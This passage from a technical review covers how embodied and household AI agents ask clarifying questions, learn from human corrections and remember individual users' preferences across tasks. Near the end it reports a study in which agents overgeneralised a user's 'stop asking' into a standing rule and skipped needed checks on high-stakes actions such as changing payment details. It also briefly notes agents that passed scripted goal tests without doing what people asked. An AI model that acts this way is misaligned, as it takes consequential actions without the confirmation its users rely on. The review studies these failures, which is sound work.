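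The measure penalizes questions surprisingly heavily. Suppose a robot that asks no questions has accuracy *a*. If it starts asking *r* questions per step, and a share *p* of them prevents an error, its score becomes (*a* + *pr*)/(1 + *r*), which is higher than *a* only if *p* is higher than *a*. A robot that is right 80% of the time without help should therefore ask only when it is more than 80% likely to be wrong. The penalty grows with the robot's accuracy, although the interruption is no worse for the person.

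*U* does reward a robot for remembering. If the robot asks the woman what she drinks only on the first of fifty requests and gets all fifty right, its question rate is 0.02 and it scores 0.98. If it never asks and always brings her coffee, it scores zero.

Designers also set a penalty for questions when they train an agent. Gao and colleagues' reward for DialFRED gives 1 for success and deducts 0.05 per question, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Ask-to-Act also deducts 0.05 for each question over the budget but gives 10 for success, so the threshold for those questions is only 0.5 percentage points.

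ASK-RL gives the robot a reward of 1 for correctly staying silent, −1 for wrongly staying silent, 1 − *c* for a necessary question and −*c* for an unnecessary one. If the robot's own guess is wrong with probability *p*, silence earns 1 − 2*p* on average and a question earns *p* − *c*, so asking is better only when *p* is greater than (1 + *c*)/3. Even when *c* is 0, the robot should stay silent unless it has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. This is because an unnecessary question then earns 0 and correct silence earns 1, although the person gets the right help either way.

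| Scheme | What a question costs | Improvement needed for it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR's setting for household tasks | 0.0005, where satisfying every preference earns 1 | 0.05 points |
| Ask-to-Act reward, over budget | 0.05, where success earns 10 | 0.5 points |
| DialFRED reward | 0.05, where success earns 1 | 5 points |
| ASK-RL reward in PACT | *c*, plus the lost reward for correct silence | More than 33 points |
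| Clarification Utility, if the silent robot is right 60% of the time | Depends on the robot's accuracy | 60 points |

The comparison is rough because success means completing a short task in DialFRED but an hour of correct help in PACT. But the penalties per question vary so widely that the choice of penalty can decide which agent looks best. The asking robot with 90% accuracy ties with the silent one under Clarification Utility, but would lead by 0.875 to 0.6 under DialFRED's penalty. The penalty also affects how many questions are too many. In DialFRED, the extra questions the agent asked mid-task added about 2.6 points of success each, which is too little to justify asking under DialFRED's penalty but more than enough under Ask-to-Act's.

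### Asking too much and too little

He and colleagues distinguish under-asking, in which a robot acts while something important is still unclear, from over-asking, in which it gets better results mainly by asking a great deal. We can't tell from the question rate alone which is happening. A robot could even do both in the same kitchen, for example by asking about every mug but never about the milk.

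More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that, without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, and its answers did not consistently improve with more reasoning. This agrees with what Yeke and colleagues found with the same model on robot instructions.

Asking more questions does not reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a text-based kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of these preferences, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% for people it had not encountered before. A model trained to ask reached 44% with about five times as many questions. Much of REVOIR's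 lead over the agent that always asked probably comes from the examples, which that agent did not have.

A cap on questions can work well even without such calculations. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer-service tasks. Limiting the models to between one and three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned without a limit. The burden measure includes the number of questions and a penalty for those that are hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people's judgments of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time.

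The robot benchmarks apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is "Tea?" or a long list of options. They also ignore timing, although *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task. A question could disrupt the woman at her desk much more during a phone call than a minute later.

When Zhang and colleagues' agents also checked each question against a memory of users' earlier answers, the burden on users fell by another 13% at the same limit, with little loss of reward. A household robot could make the same check to avoid repeatedly asking someone whether she takes milk.

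## Correction and rating while the agent acts

A robot that checks its memory before asking about milk can save the woman at her desk a question, but its memory may be wrong. If she gave up milk last week, the robot won't know to ask, but she will notice when it reaches for the carton. Anything she says or does to show that the action was wrong is corrective feedback.

Because the person starts a correction, it can reach errors that the agent had no reason to suspect, whereas an answer covers only what the agent was unsure enough to ask about. Corrections require someone to be watching, however. A person can stop the robot's arm as it reaches for the milk, but she won't see the robot use the wrong sponge in another room.

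### What different corrections reveal

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reviews outside help for learning agents and separates planned assistance, which arrives at a set time, from interactive assistance, which can arrive at any moment. A collection of demonstrations is planned assistance, while corrections are usually interactive and come in several forms.

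| Form | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken correction | "No, the blue cup" | That the action was wrong and, if she is specific, what would be right | Whether she wants the blue cup today or always |
| Taking over control | She moves the arm to the blue cup | A good movement from this position | Why the robot's own movement was wrong |
| Rating | She presses a "bad" button as the arm nears the white cup | That things were getting worse at that moment | What would have been better |
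| Comparison of two attempts | She watches two recordings and picks one | Which attempt is better | Why, and whether either was good enough |

A correction doesn't show which kind of knowledge the robot lacked. A user may pull a robot's arm away from a white cup because the cup is cracked, because she meant a different one this time, or because she dislikes drinking from it. A few words from her would identify the reason, but a takeover or a rating would not.

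### Why demonstrations alone teach recovery badly

The best-developed theory of correction covers how an agent recovers from its own mistakes, which is a simpler problem than learning preferences. Flawless demonstrations like ALFRED's don't show how to recover. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating an expert. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the program never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help, because the expert jumped from a distance in those too.

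Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly in a share ε of the situations the expert visits, and a task has *T* steps. One wrong action can lead to unfamiliar situations, where the imitator makes further mistakes. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of a first mistake at each step is about ε, and on average half the task remains, so the expected number of wrong steps is about *T* × ε × *T*/2. The general bound, *T*²ε, also grows with the square of the task's length.

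Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the expert correct the agent in the situations it gets itself into:

1. The agent trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It acts by itself and records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these with the action they would have taken there.
4. The agent trains again on all the data so far, then returns to step 2.

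The bound on the extra cost is now *uT*ε plus a constant, where *T* is the task's length and ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* stays small, the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*.

The table shows the difference for an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand steps. Fifty steps is about the length of an ALFRED demonstration.

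| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 107 | 0.5 |

The better bound requires that mistakes be easy to undo. If the agent slices the only apple and the expert can't rescue the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. The agent must also be able to learn a policy that does well across all the situations it has collected, which can be harder than copying the expert only in situations the expert reaches. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, and the guarantee covers the best policy from those rounds, which may not be the last. Finally, the analysis treats whatever the expert says as correct.

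In a kart-racing game with a human expert, 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, produced a driver that never fell off the track. A driver trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more of them. DAgger needs a source of right answers, but that source doesn't have to be a person. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, like the program that supplied the shortest route in Room-to-Room.

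Later theory weakened the case for correction, then partly restored it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that demonstrations alone can also achieve linear growth. Their result requires a particular training objective, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model that can represent that expert exactly. Under these conditions alone, expert labels on the agent's own attempts bring no improvement for the same number of attempts.

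Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that an expert doesn't have to label whole attempts. When they count each labelled situation separately, correction has the better guarantee as long as mistakes are easy to undo. On several simulated movement tasks, their method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels, though the experts were trained networks, not people.

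Robot arms are a harder case because their movements are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. This result applies to simple policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation. Planning several movements at once or using more varied demonstrations can avoid the problem. But if disturbances can grow by themselves, some tasks cannot be learned from demonstrations alone. An arm carrying a full cup therefore probably needs correction more than an ALFRED agent choosing among 13 actions.

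None of this theory distinguishes a preference from any other feature of the expert's behaviour. It covers preferences only if the expert is the person the robot works for. Even then, a hundred demonstrations of her making tea won't show what she wants the robot to do when the tea spills.

### DeepMind's playroom agents

In 2022, DeepMind reported a large effort to train embodied agents on human judgement. The agents acted in a simulated house based on the Playroom, which *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes as a randomised set of rooms with toys and household objects. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, follows the instructions or answers the questions.

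Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a solver agent to imitate people, then recorded it working with human setters. In some sessions a second person watched, took control when the agent was failing, and then handed control back. Raters later marked moments of progress or regress in the recordings, such as picking up the right object or dropping it. They made about 14 marks per five-minute session and 5.1 million in all.

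The team chose marks over comparisons because two free-form sessions, with different rooms, conversations and tasks, are hard to compare. They compared moments within a session instead. A positive mark between moments *t* and *t*′ means that the rater prefers the later one, and the team trained a model *U* to fit

*P*(*t*′ preferred to *t*) = σ(*U*(*t*′) − *U*(*t*)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, gives 88%. The agent's reward at each step is the rise or fall in *U*, so it gains by reaching situations that raters would see as progress.

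In live five-minute sessions, human setters judged the final agent successful 89% of the time, 93% of the rate for people in the same role. In another test, agents that the team trained on rewards from a program that checked six kinds of scripted task did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from real people. This is direct evidence that an agent can get good at passing a program's goal test without getting good at doing what people ask.

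The method is of little use for learning individual preferences, though, because *U* learns what raters in general regard as progress. The raters weren't the people who had given the instructions, and *U* receives images and dialogue but no information about who is speaking. The agent also practised against recordings of setters rather than live ones, so it couldn't get answers to clarification questions.

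Abramson and colleagues also warn that marks may make agents short-sighted. If raters often mark an action as a setback, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

### BASALT, where people are the judges

The MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, set four tasks in the game Minecraft: find a cave, build a scenic waterfall, pen up animals in a village and build a village house. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) says the organisers chose tasks whose rewards they expected to be hard to program. Each task came with a short English description and a set of human demonstrations. *BEDD* (2023), which presents the competition's data, argues that BASALT, unlike most other benchmarks, needs human feedback to identify the task.

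*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams could use any method, and their training programs could ask people questions. The organisers retrained the leading agents with up to ten hours of such feedback. Judges then watched pairs of videos and chose which agent had done the task better. The organisers used thousands of these choices to calculate a rating for each agent, much as chess players are rated from their games.

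The results gave little support to the idea of learning from feedback. One team in 2021 trained a reward model on comparisons that, for lack of time, it generated by rule, for instance by always ranking a human clip above an agent's. The model predicted these choices more than 80% of the time, but the agent didn't behave visibly better, apparently because it is much easier to tell a human's clip from an agent's than to judge how good a waterfall is.

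*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest. Two expert players had average scores of 2.43 and 2.17, the winning team 0.73, a basic imitation agent −0.32 and a random agent −1.35. The winners combined trained models with hand-written scripts. Two teams that learned from people's comparisons scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the basic imitation agent. This is weak evidence against their approach, because much of one team's effort went into getting incompatible software to work together, and the teams had at most ten hours of human feedback. By comparison, DeepMind's raters annotated about 365,000 sessions, or roughly 30,000 hours of video if each ran its full length.

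The judging had problems too. In 2021, the judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. In 2022, the figure fell to between 27% and 44%. The agents were better that year, but the organisers had also changed the pool of judges.

BASALT replaces the programmed goal test with human opinion, but the agent gets no feedback during the test because judges respond only after the video ends. Whether a waterfall is scenic is a matter of taste, but the rating pools the judges' choices, so the agent's best strategy is to build what most of them like.

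### Correcting a robot in motion

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) lets people correct a two-armed robot by speaking to it. One part of the system chooses the next step and describes it in words, and a second part turns those words into movement. A spoken correction overrides the first part, which later learns from it. Across three long tasks, the system's success rate was 20% higher than the original's, with spoken corrections as the only extra training signal.

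The robots still failed often with live corrections, even though the person was in effect choosing the steps almost perfectly. Most of the remaining errors came from the part that moves the arms. Correcting a robot's choice of step doesn't make it able to carry out that step, and LIBERO-PeRM's robots had a similar difficulty with written preferences.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes an agent that learns from people who take over its controls. The main test uses a driving simulator. The screen shows where the car will go over the next ten steps (about one second) if it continues as it is. If the path looks bad, the person steers with a gamepad.

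Older methods learn from a takeover only at the point where it happens. Cai and colleagues assume that the agent would have repeated its mistake over the next few steps and that the same correction would have helped there too. For the current situation and each of the next four predicted ones, they store a pair consisting of the person's action *a*⁺ and the agent's rejected action *a*⁻. Training then reduces

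−log σ(β log π(*a*⁺ | *s*) − β log π(*a*⁻ | *s*)),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A second term trains the agent to imitate what the person did.

After 10,000 steps of training with real people, the agent completed 76% of test drives, while the next best method completed 46%. People had steered for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% under the next best method. An agent that imitated 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of the drives, which is consistent with the theory of compounding errors.

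The rejected actions matter as much as the corrections. In tests with a trained network standing in for the person, the method completed 81% of drives, but only 38% when Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected actions with random ones. A takeover is therefore more informative than a demonstration of the same movement, because it also shows what the person wanted to prevent.

"Preference" in the paper's title means a choice between two actions at one moment, not something a person wants across many requests. Participants were told to put safety first and then to guide the car towards their own driving style. But the test scored safe arrival and progress along the route, so it can't show whether the car learned anyone's style. The study had only five participants, all students with driving licences and gaming experience, who practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row.

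### New instructions partway through a task

People also interrupt robots to ask for something else. If the woman calls out "And wipe the counter" while the robot is fetching her cup, she isn't correcting it, but the robot faces the same problem of changing its plan without losing track of the rest. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, address this with a system that makes one of four decisions:

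- It fuses the new task with the current one if both need the same place, so the robot wipes the counter while it is in the kitchen.
- It queues the task for later if the task belongs elsewhere.
- It asks a question if the action or place is unclear.
- It interrupts the current task for an emergency or an explicit order to do something first.

CIRRA inserts new steps into the existing plan instead of rewriting the whole plan. It divides the remaining steps by location, looks for a matching location, and has a language model reject conflicts and choose where to insert the new steps. Every step also has a label for whether the robot may stop immediately, only at a safe point, or only after finishing the step. Without these labels, a robot might stop halfway through a movement and drop what it is holding.

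The team's text-based benchmark, CHIRP, has 120 episodes, many of them paired so that nearly the same request arrives at different points in the task. CIRRA made the right decision in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 44.2% for the best method that rewrites the plan. But a small language model that just picked one of the four decisions reached 59.2%, and with a larger model this simpler approach scored 87.5%, close to CIRRA's 91.6%. The correct answers also follow CIRRA's own rules for when to fuse or queue, which favours the system. CIRRA's advantage may be stronger in carrying out the decision, since some competing methods dropped or reordered steps they had already committed to, one of them in 84 of the 120 episodes.

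In 125 trials on a humanoid robot with two tables, CIRRA decided correctly 95.6% of the time and always interrupted at the right moment. The other methods interrupted at the right moment in at most 51.6% of trials on average, but none considered whether a step could be stopped safely. Zhang and colleagues left out trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object.

A system built this way handles additions, such as "And wipe the counter", better than corrections, such as "Forget the tea". Outside emergencies, it keeps every step of the existing plan in its original order, and none of its four decisions cancels a step.

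### Feedback that is costly, late, vague or wrong

Watching an agent takes effort even when nothing goes wrong. Cai and colleagues' participants steered for 29% of the steps but had to watch all of them. Seeing the predicted path should make this easier, since the person doesn't have to imagine where the car is heading, but the count of steered steps doesn't measure how tiring the watching was. Watching for twelve minutes, the length of a whole training run, is reasonable for a driving simulator, but few people would supervise a kitchen robot that closely every day.

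Li and Zhang's analysis gives a rough rule for when correction is worth this effort. Let *C* be the effort of giving one corrective label relative to one step of ordinary demonstration, *R* the highest possible score for a task, and *u* the most that one mistake can lower the score. Their guarantee favours correction when *C* is much smaller than *R*/*u*. In a 50-step task worth one point per step, where no mistake lowers the score by more than a point, *R*/*u* is 50, so correction is worthwhile even if each label takes several times the effort of a demonstration step. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, *R*/*u* is 1 and the advantage disappears.

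Late feedback can be credited to the wrong action. If an agent takes ten steps per second, a person who takes half a second to react presses the button five steps after the mistake, when the agent may be doing something sensible. Showing the agent's predicted path reduces this problem because the person can intervene before the mistake happens. DeepMind's raters avoided it by marking recordings at their own pace, but their marks came too late to help the person in the session.

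Silence is the vaguest feedback, because people sometimes let mistakes pass. Cai and colleagues' method is cautious about this and trains only on the moments when someone took over.

Mistaken corrections are harder to guard against. DAgger treats the expert's labels as the truth, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an expert who always knows and demonstrates the best action. Their method could magnify an error because it stores each correction for five situations. Bignold and colleagues note that inaccurate or inconsistent advice limits how much an agent can gain, and that several advisers may contradict each other. In a household, contradictory corrections may both be right. If the woman moves the robot's arm to the blue cup and her husband moves it to the white one, a robot that pools their corrections will treat a difference in taste as noise.

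## Learning one person's preferences over repeated tasks

A robot that keeps a separate record for each person can give a woman her blue cup and her husband his white one. The records help only if the robot serves the same people again, and in most embodied benchmarks it never does. When every episode has a new user, or no user at all, nothing the agent learned about the last person can improve its next score, so training on such a benchmark doesn't reward remembering a person's preferences.

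One episode is also too little to establish a preference. If the woman asks for tea on Monday, the robot can't tell whether she always wants tea, wants it only when she is sleepy, or just felt like it that day. Even if she tells the robot that she always drinks tea, only a later request can show whether it remembered.

A test of preference learning therefore needs the same user across episodes. It also needs new scenes, because in an unchanged scene a robot can repeat a successful movement without having learned why it was right. *Pack It My Way* (2026) describes a simple way to check what the robot has learned. A robot places an object in a preset spot, the person corrects the placement, and the system stores the correction as a position relative to two other objects. The experimenters then move those two objects, and the robot has to place the first object in the same position relative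 to them. A robot that had stored only coordinates would put it in the wrong place.

Preferences can also depend on the situation, such as tea when sleepy and coffee otherwise, and they change over time. Few embodied benchmarks cover all of this. In *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025), each episode's description tells the agent which objects belong to whom, so the agent has nothing to carry over from one episode to the next. MEMENTO, the benchmark with the favourite cup, tests whether the agent remembers a user, but only in familiar scenes and with fixed preferences. *CarryOn* (2026) includes sandwich-making trials on a real robot, which check whether the robot remembers a person's preferences between conversations and changes its plan when the person revises them.

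### Forty users who change their minds

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark with all of these features to test PAHF, their method for combining questions and corrections. The benchmark has 40 simulated users, each with rules in nine categories, including drinks, snacks and storage. One user, Alex, usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. A language model simulates Alex from a written description.

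The experiment has four phases. Each phase has 30 requests per user, or 1,200 across the 40 users:

1. **Learning.** The agent starts with an empty memory and works through the requests several times, with whatever questions or corrections its design allows.
2. **Test.** The same users make new requests in new scenes. The agent gets no answers or corrections and has to rely on its memory.
3. **Change.** The requests from the first phase return, but every user now has different preferences.
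4. **Second test.** The agent again works from memory alone, and the new preferences determine the right choices.

The benchmark is barely embodied. The agent reads a list of objects and chooses one of four written actions, such as picking up the herbal tea, so random guessing would score 25%. It doesn't see or move anything. The request also states Alex's condition, as in "I'm drowsy, could you bring me something to drink?", so the agent never has to notice that Alex looks tired. The scores measure memory and choice.

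PAHF's memory is a collection of short notes in plain English, with a separate set for each user. For each request, the system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the notes most similar to the request and the scene, and a language model summarises whatever is relevant.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent may ask one question.
3. The agent chooses an option, and if the choice is wrong, the user corrects it.
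4. A language model checks whether the user's answer or correction contains anything personal, and discards remarks such as "Thank you".
5. A language model condenses the useful part into a note.
6. If a very similar note already exists, the model merges the two. Otherwise, the system adds a new one.

PAHF stores the user's answers to questions it asks before acting and any corrections the user gives afterwards. Liang and colleagues compared it with an agent that could only ask questions, an agent that only received corrections, and an agent that had no lasting memory. All four used GPT-4o. The table shows their success rates in the two test phases.

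| Agent | After learning | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

### Why the agent that only asks gets stuck

The questions-only agent lost 18 percentage points and ended up below the agent without memory. Like the robot that asked only once in the drinks example, it relied on answers it had received earlier. It had a note that Avery, another user, preferred herbal tea, so it kept bringing tea after Avery switched to coffee. It rarely asked anything in the third phase.

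Its score fell below that of the agent without memory partly because of how the benchmark was designed, however. The agent without memory learned nothing between the two tests, yet its score rose by 12.5 points, so the new preferences must have been easier to guess. Liang and colleagues gave the original users unconventional tastes, then reversed those tastes to create the new preferences, many of which were probably conventional as a result. For example, the original Alex wants herbal tea when drowsy, in order to rest, while the new Alex wants an energy drink, which is closer to what most people would guess. If the new preferences had been as hard to guess as the old ones, the two agents might have scored about the same.

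The same agent did much better in a second version of the experiment, set in an online shop. After users' tastes changed, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 56.0%, while the agent without memory stayed at about 27%. Liang and colleagues reshuffled each user's tastes at random here instead of reversing them, so some old notes probably remained true. The agent also had to match several product features with only one question per task, which may have left it more to ask about. An agent that only asks questions is therefore most at risk when its notes look complete and the person's tastes have changed a lot.

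Real people seldom reverse all their preferences at once. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, simulates more gradual change. Between some tasks, a user gains, drops or modifies one preference, and the rest stay the same. The agent then has to update one note without altering the others.

PAHF's benchmark barely tests this. In one published example, the agent summarised before the change that Avery likes herbal tea but prefers iced tea when thirsty. After one correction, the summary mentions only coffee. The exception may still be in the agent's notes, since the summary covers only what seems relevant to the request. But even if the merging step had deleted the exception, the benchmark might well not penalise the loss, because the change replaces the exceptions too.

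### Whether an agent needs both questions and corrections

Liang and colleagues conclude that only the combination of questions and corrections gives robust performance. The results after the change don't support so strong a claim, since PAHF scored 68.8% (±1.3 points) and the corrections-only agent scored 68.3% (±1.2). The paper's text reports a larger gap after the change, 70.5% against 67.9%, but its table lists those scores under the first test. Even that 2.6-point difference is close to the combined uncertainty of the two scores, which is about 2.3 points if the margins are standard errors.

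Some evidence suggests that PAHF has a small advantage. Liang and colleagues repeated the household experiment with a different agent model, a different model simulating the users, and a different way of storing notes. Together with the main run, their tables give eight comparisons between the two agents, and PAHF scores higher in all of them. Its lead is under three points in seven comparisons and 7.2 points in the other, which is the first test with GPT-4.1 simulating the users.

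Questions help more clearly on the first pass through the requests, when the agents that could ask made substantially fewer mistakes. The corrections-only agent had to bring the wrong thing and be corrected to learn, but it had several more passes to catch up before the test. The final success rate doesn't count these early errors, which a real user would have to put up with.

A stronger model made better use of corrections but didn't solve the problem of stale notes. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF's scores rose to 82.3% and 78.8%, but the questions-only agent's score still fell from 52.8% to 35.1%. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but without corrections they would have no more evidence of Avery's switch to coffee than older models do.

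### Learning from what people already do

Other systems learn about a person mainly by watching, which takes less effort from that person. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents APOLLO, which learns where someone keeps things from five earlier arrangements of the same room. For each loose object, APOLLO either chooses a surface or leaves the object out because it predicts the person wouldn't want it there. Collin and Ayub call this second choice "abstention", though it doesn't involve doubt or asking the user.

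APOLLO trains a small model from scratch for each person and room. The model gives every surface a probability, and if the two highest are too close, the system passes the object to a large language model. Other robots use this confusion threshold to decide when to ask the user, but in APOLLO the language model can only make another prediction from the same evidence.

On PARSEC's arrangements by real people, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM, the best earlier program, which is built on GPT-4. The small model alone also reached 59%, running on an ordinary processor and having seen five arrangements. APOLLO sent only 23% of the objects to the language model.

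PARSEC has no objects that should be left out, so Collin and Ayub generated a new dataset, APOR. A language model simulated 30 users, each following one of ten habits, such as crowding every surface or keeping everything within low reach. Nobody checked the results against real people's preferences.

| Program | All objects | Objects to place | Objects to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
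| APOLLO's small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

The language model chooses surfaces better than the small model but is worse at recognising what to leave out. The overall scores are weaker than they look, because about 30% of the objects, averaged over the ten habits, belonged nowhere in the room. A program that left everything out would therefore score roughly 30% and beat ContextSortLM.

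The users in APOR are also simpler than most people probably are. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of kitchens and living rooms and then answer a questionnaire about their reasons. The answers supported four distinct considerations: what fits the space, what is easy to reach, what belongs together, and where other people would expect to find things. Fashae and colleagues describe a person's preference as four weights, one for each consideration, so someone who cares a lot about easy reach may still put the cleaning fluid on a high shelf if the other considerations outweigh it.

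*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) studies a different kind of preference: which tasks a person does alone and which they hand to the robot. The system watches the person through a camera. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as lifting, bending, reaching overhead and remembering. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the tasks the person hands over from the ones they keep.

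When the person makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", the vision-language model suggests up to ten tasks and scores how relevant each one is to the situation. PARAssist multiplies this by the estimated chance that the person would want help with a task of that kind:

overall score = relevance × preference.

Suppose pressing the washer's buttons has a relevance of 0.9, but this person almost always does such things alone, so the preference score is 0.2. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of 0.18. Fetching a heavy bottle of detergent, with a relevance of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.9, scores 0.54 and ranks higher. In the household tests, the robot offers the two best suggestions and the person chooses. The person still has to answer a question, but an easier one than "What do you want me to do?"

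Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with three invented histories that all ended with the same laundry video and the same request. When the person had previously asked only for help with reaching high places, PARAssist most often suggested taking a garment off the top of the dryer. When they had asked only for help with bending down, it most often suggested picking up a sock from the floor, and when they had asked only for help with heavy lifting, it most often suggested fetching the detergent. At least one of its two suggestions was useful and matched the person's history in 29 of 30 trials. Without the preference score, neither suggestion matched the history in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting trials.

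The final scene was always the same, so the differences must have come from the history. In these histories, the person never reached high without help and never asked for help with anything else, whereas real requests would be more mixed. No outside users took part. With the settings that gave these results, the vision-language model took about a minute to produce its suggestions, and many people would have started the washer themselves by then.

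| System | What it learns about a person | Evidence | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAHF | Which object or place they want, and under what conditions | Answers and corrections | Rewrites a note after a correction |
| APOLLO | Where each object belongs, if anywhere | Five finished arrangements | None, unless someone retrains it |
| PARAssist | Which kinds of task they hand over | Tasks they do alone and tasks they request | Retrains before each request on the past seven days |

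PARAssist's seven-day window lets it adapt to changes in a person's preferences without any correction, but anything the person does less than once a week drops out of the window before they do it again.

### How far one answer reaches

All these systems have to decide which later situations an answer, correction or observation applies to. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user called Kate tells the robot her favourite drink is Coke. The next day the robot brings her Coke again, and she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Her first answer was true, but the robot applied it too widely.

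*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "reach" of a correction. In its example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, close to the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. On the next delivery, the laptop is in the middle of the table, so the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

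Language models tend to overgeneralize when they write notes about a user's preferences. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), software agents carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. Across five models, agents turned this into a standing rule in 69% to 94% of the notes they then wrote. One note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

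The agents later received these notes during unrelated, high-stakes simulated tasks, such as changing payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time without notes, but 66% to 81% of the time with them, depending on the type of task. Giving the agents the original conversation instead of a note usually led to fewer skipped checks, but the rate still reached 60% in some conditions. The agents therefore overgeneralised both when they wrote notes and when they read them.

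PAHF also compresses what people say into short notes, so it may face the same risk. A household robot, for example, might hear "Don't ask, just pour it" about milk and later apply the same rule to medicine. Keeping complete records has drawbacks too. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, every model did worse as the number of past episodes in its prompt increased. But replacing full records with summaries cut a small model's success rate from 63% to 43%, though it made no difference to GPT-4o.

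Assistants have difficulty keeping a person's preferences for different situations apart, even with months of contact. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested software assistants over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. The users had preferences about how the assistant should help, such as whether it should check before acting, and these often differed between work and private life. Assistants without memory chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those that kept their notes in one file.

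In 25% of cases, assistants with the file were right both before and after a preference changed, compared with 11% for assistants without memory. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, they got both right only 14% of the time, compared with 22% without memory. For example, one user had asked in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and most of the assistants then applied it at work as well.

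Three other memory systems, which retrieved stored material by its similarity to the current message, did no better than having no memory. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, these systems retrieved an applicable preference only 7 times out of 334. PAHF also searches by similarity, but its task makes this easier because a request for a drink resembles a note about drinks, whereas a wish not to be interrupted during phone calls doesn't resemble any particular request. When Li and colleagues put the correct preference directly into the prompt, the assistants chose the right behaviour at least 96% of the time, so most of the errors came from memory.

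CRAFT uses later feedback to try to infer how broadly a correction applies. If the robot has already received feedback on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it follows that feedback. Otherwise, it combines its memory of similar scenes with about 1,800 possible rules and a simple learned model, and gives more weight to whichever has predicted earlier feedback best.

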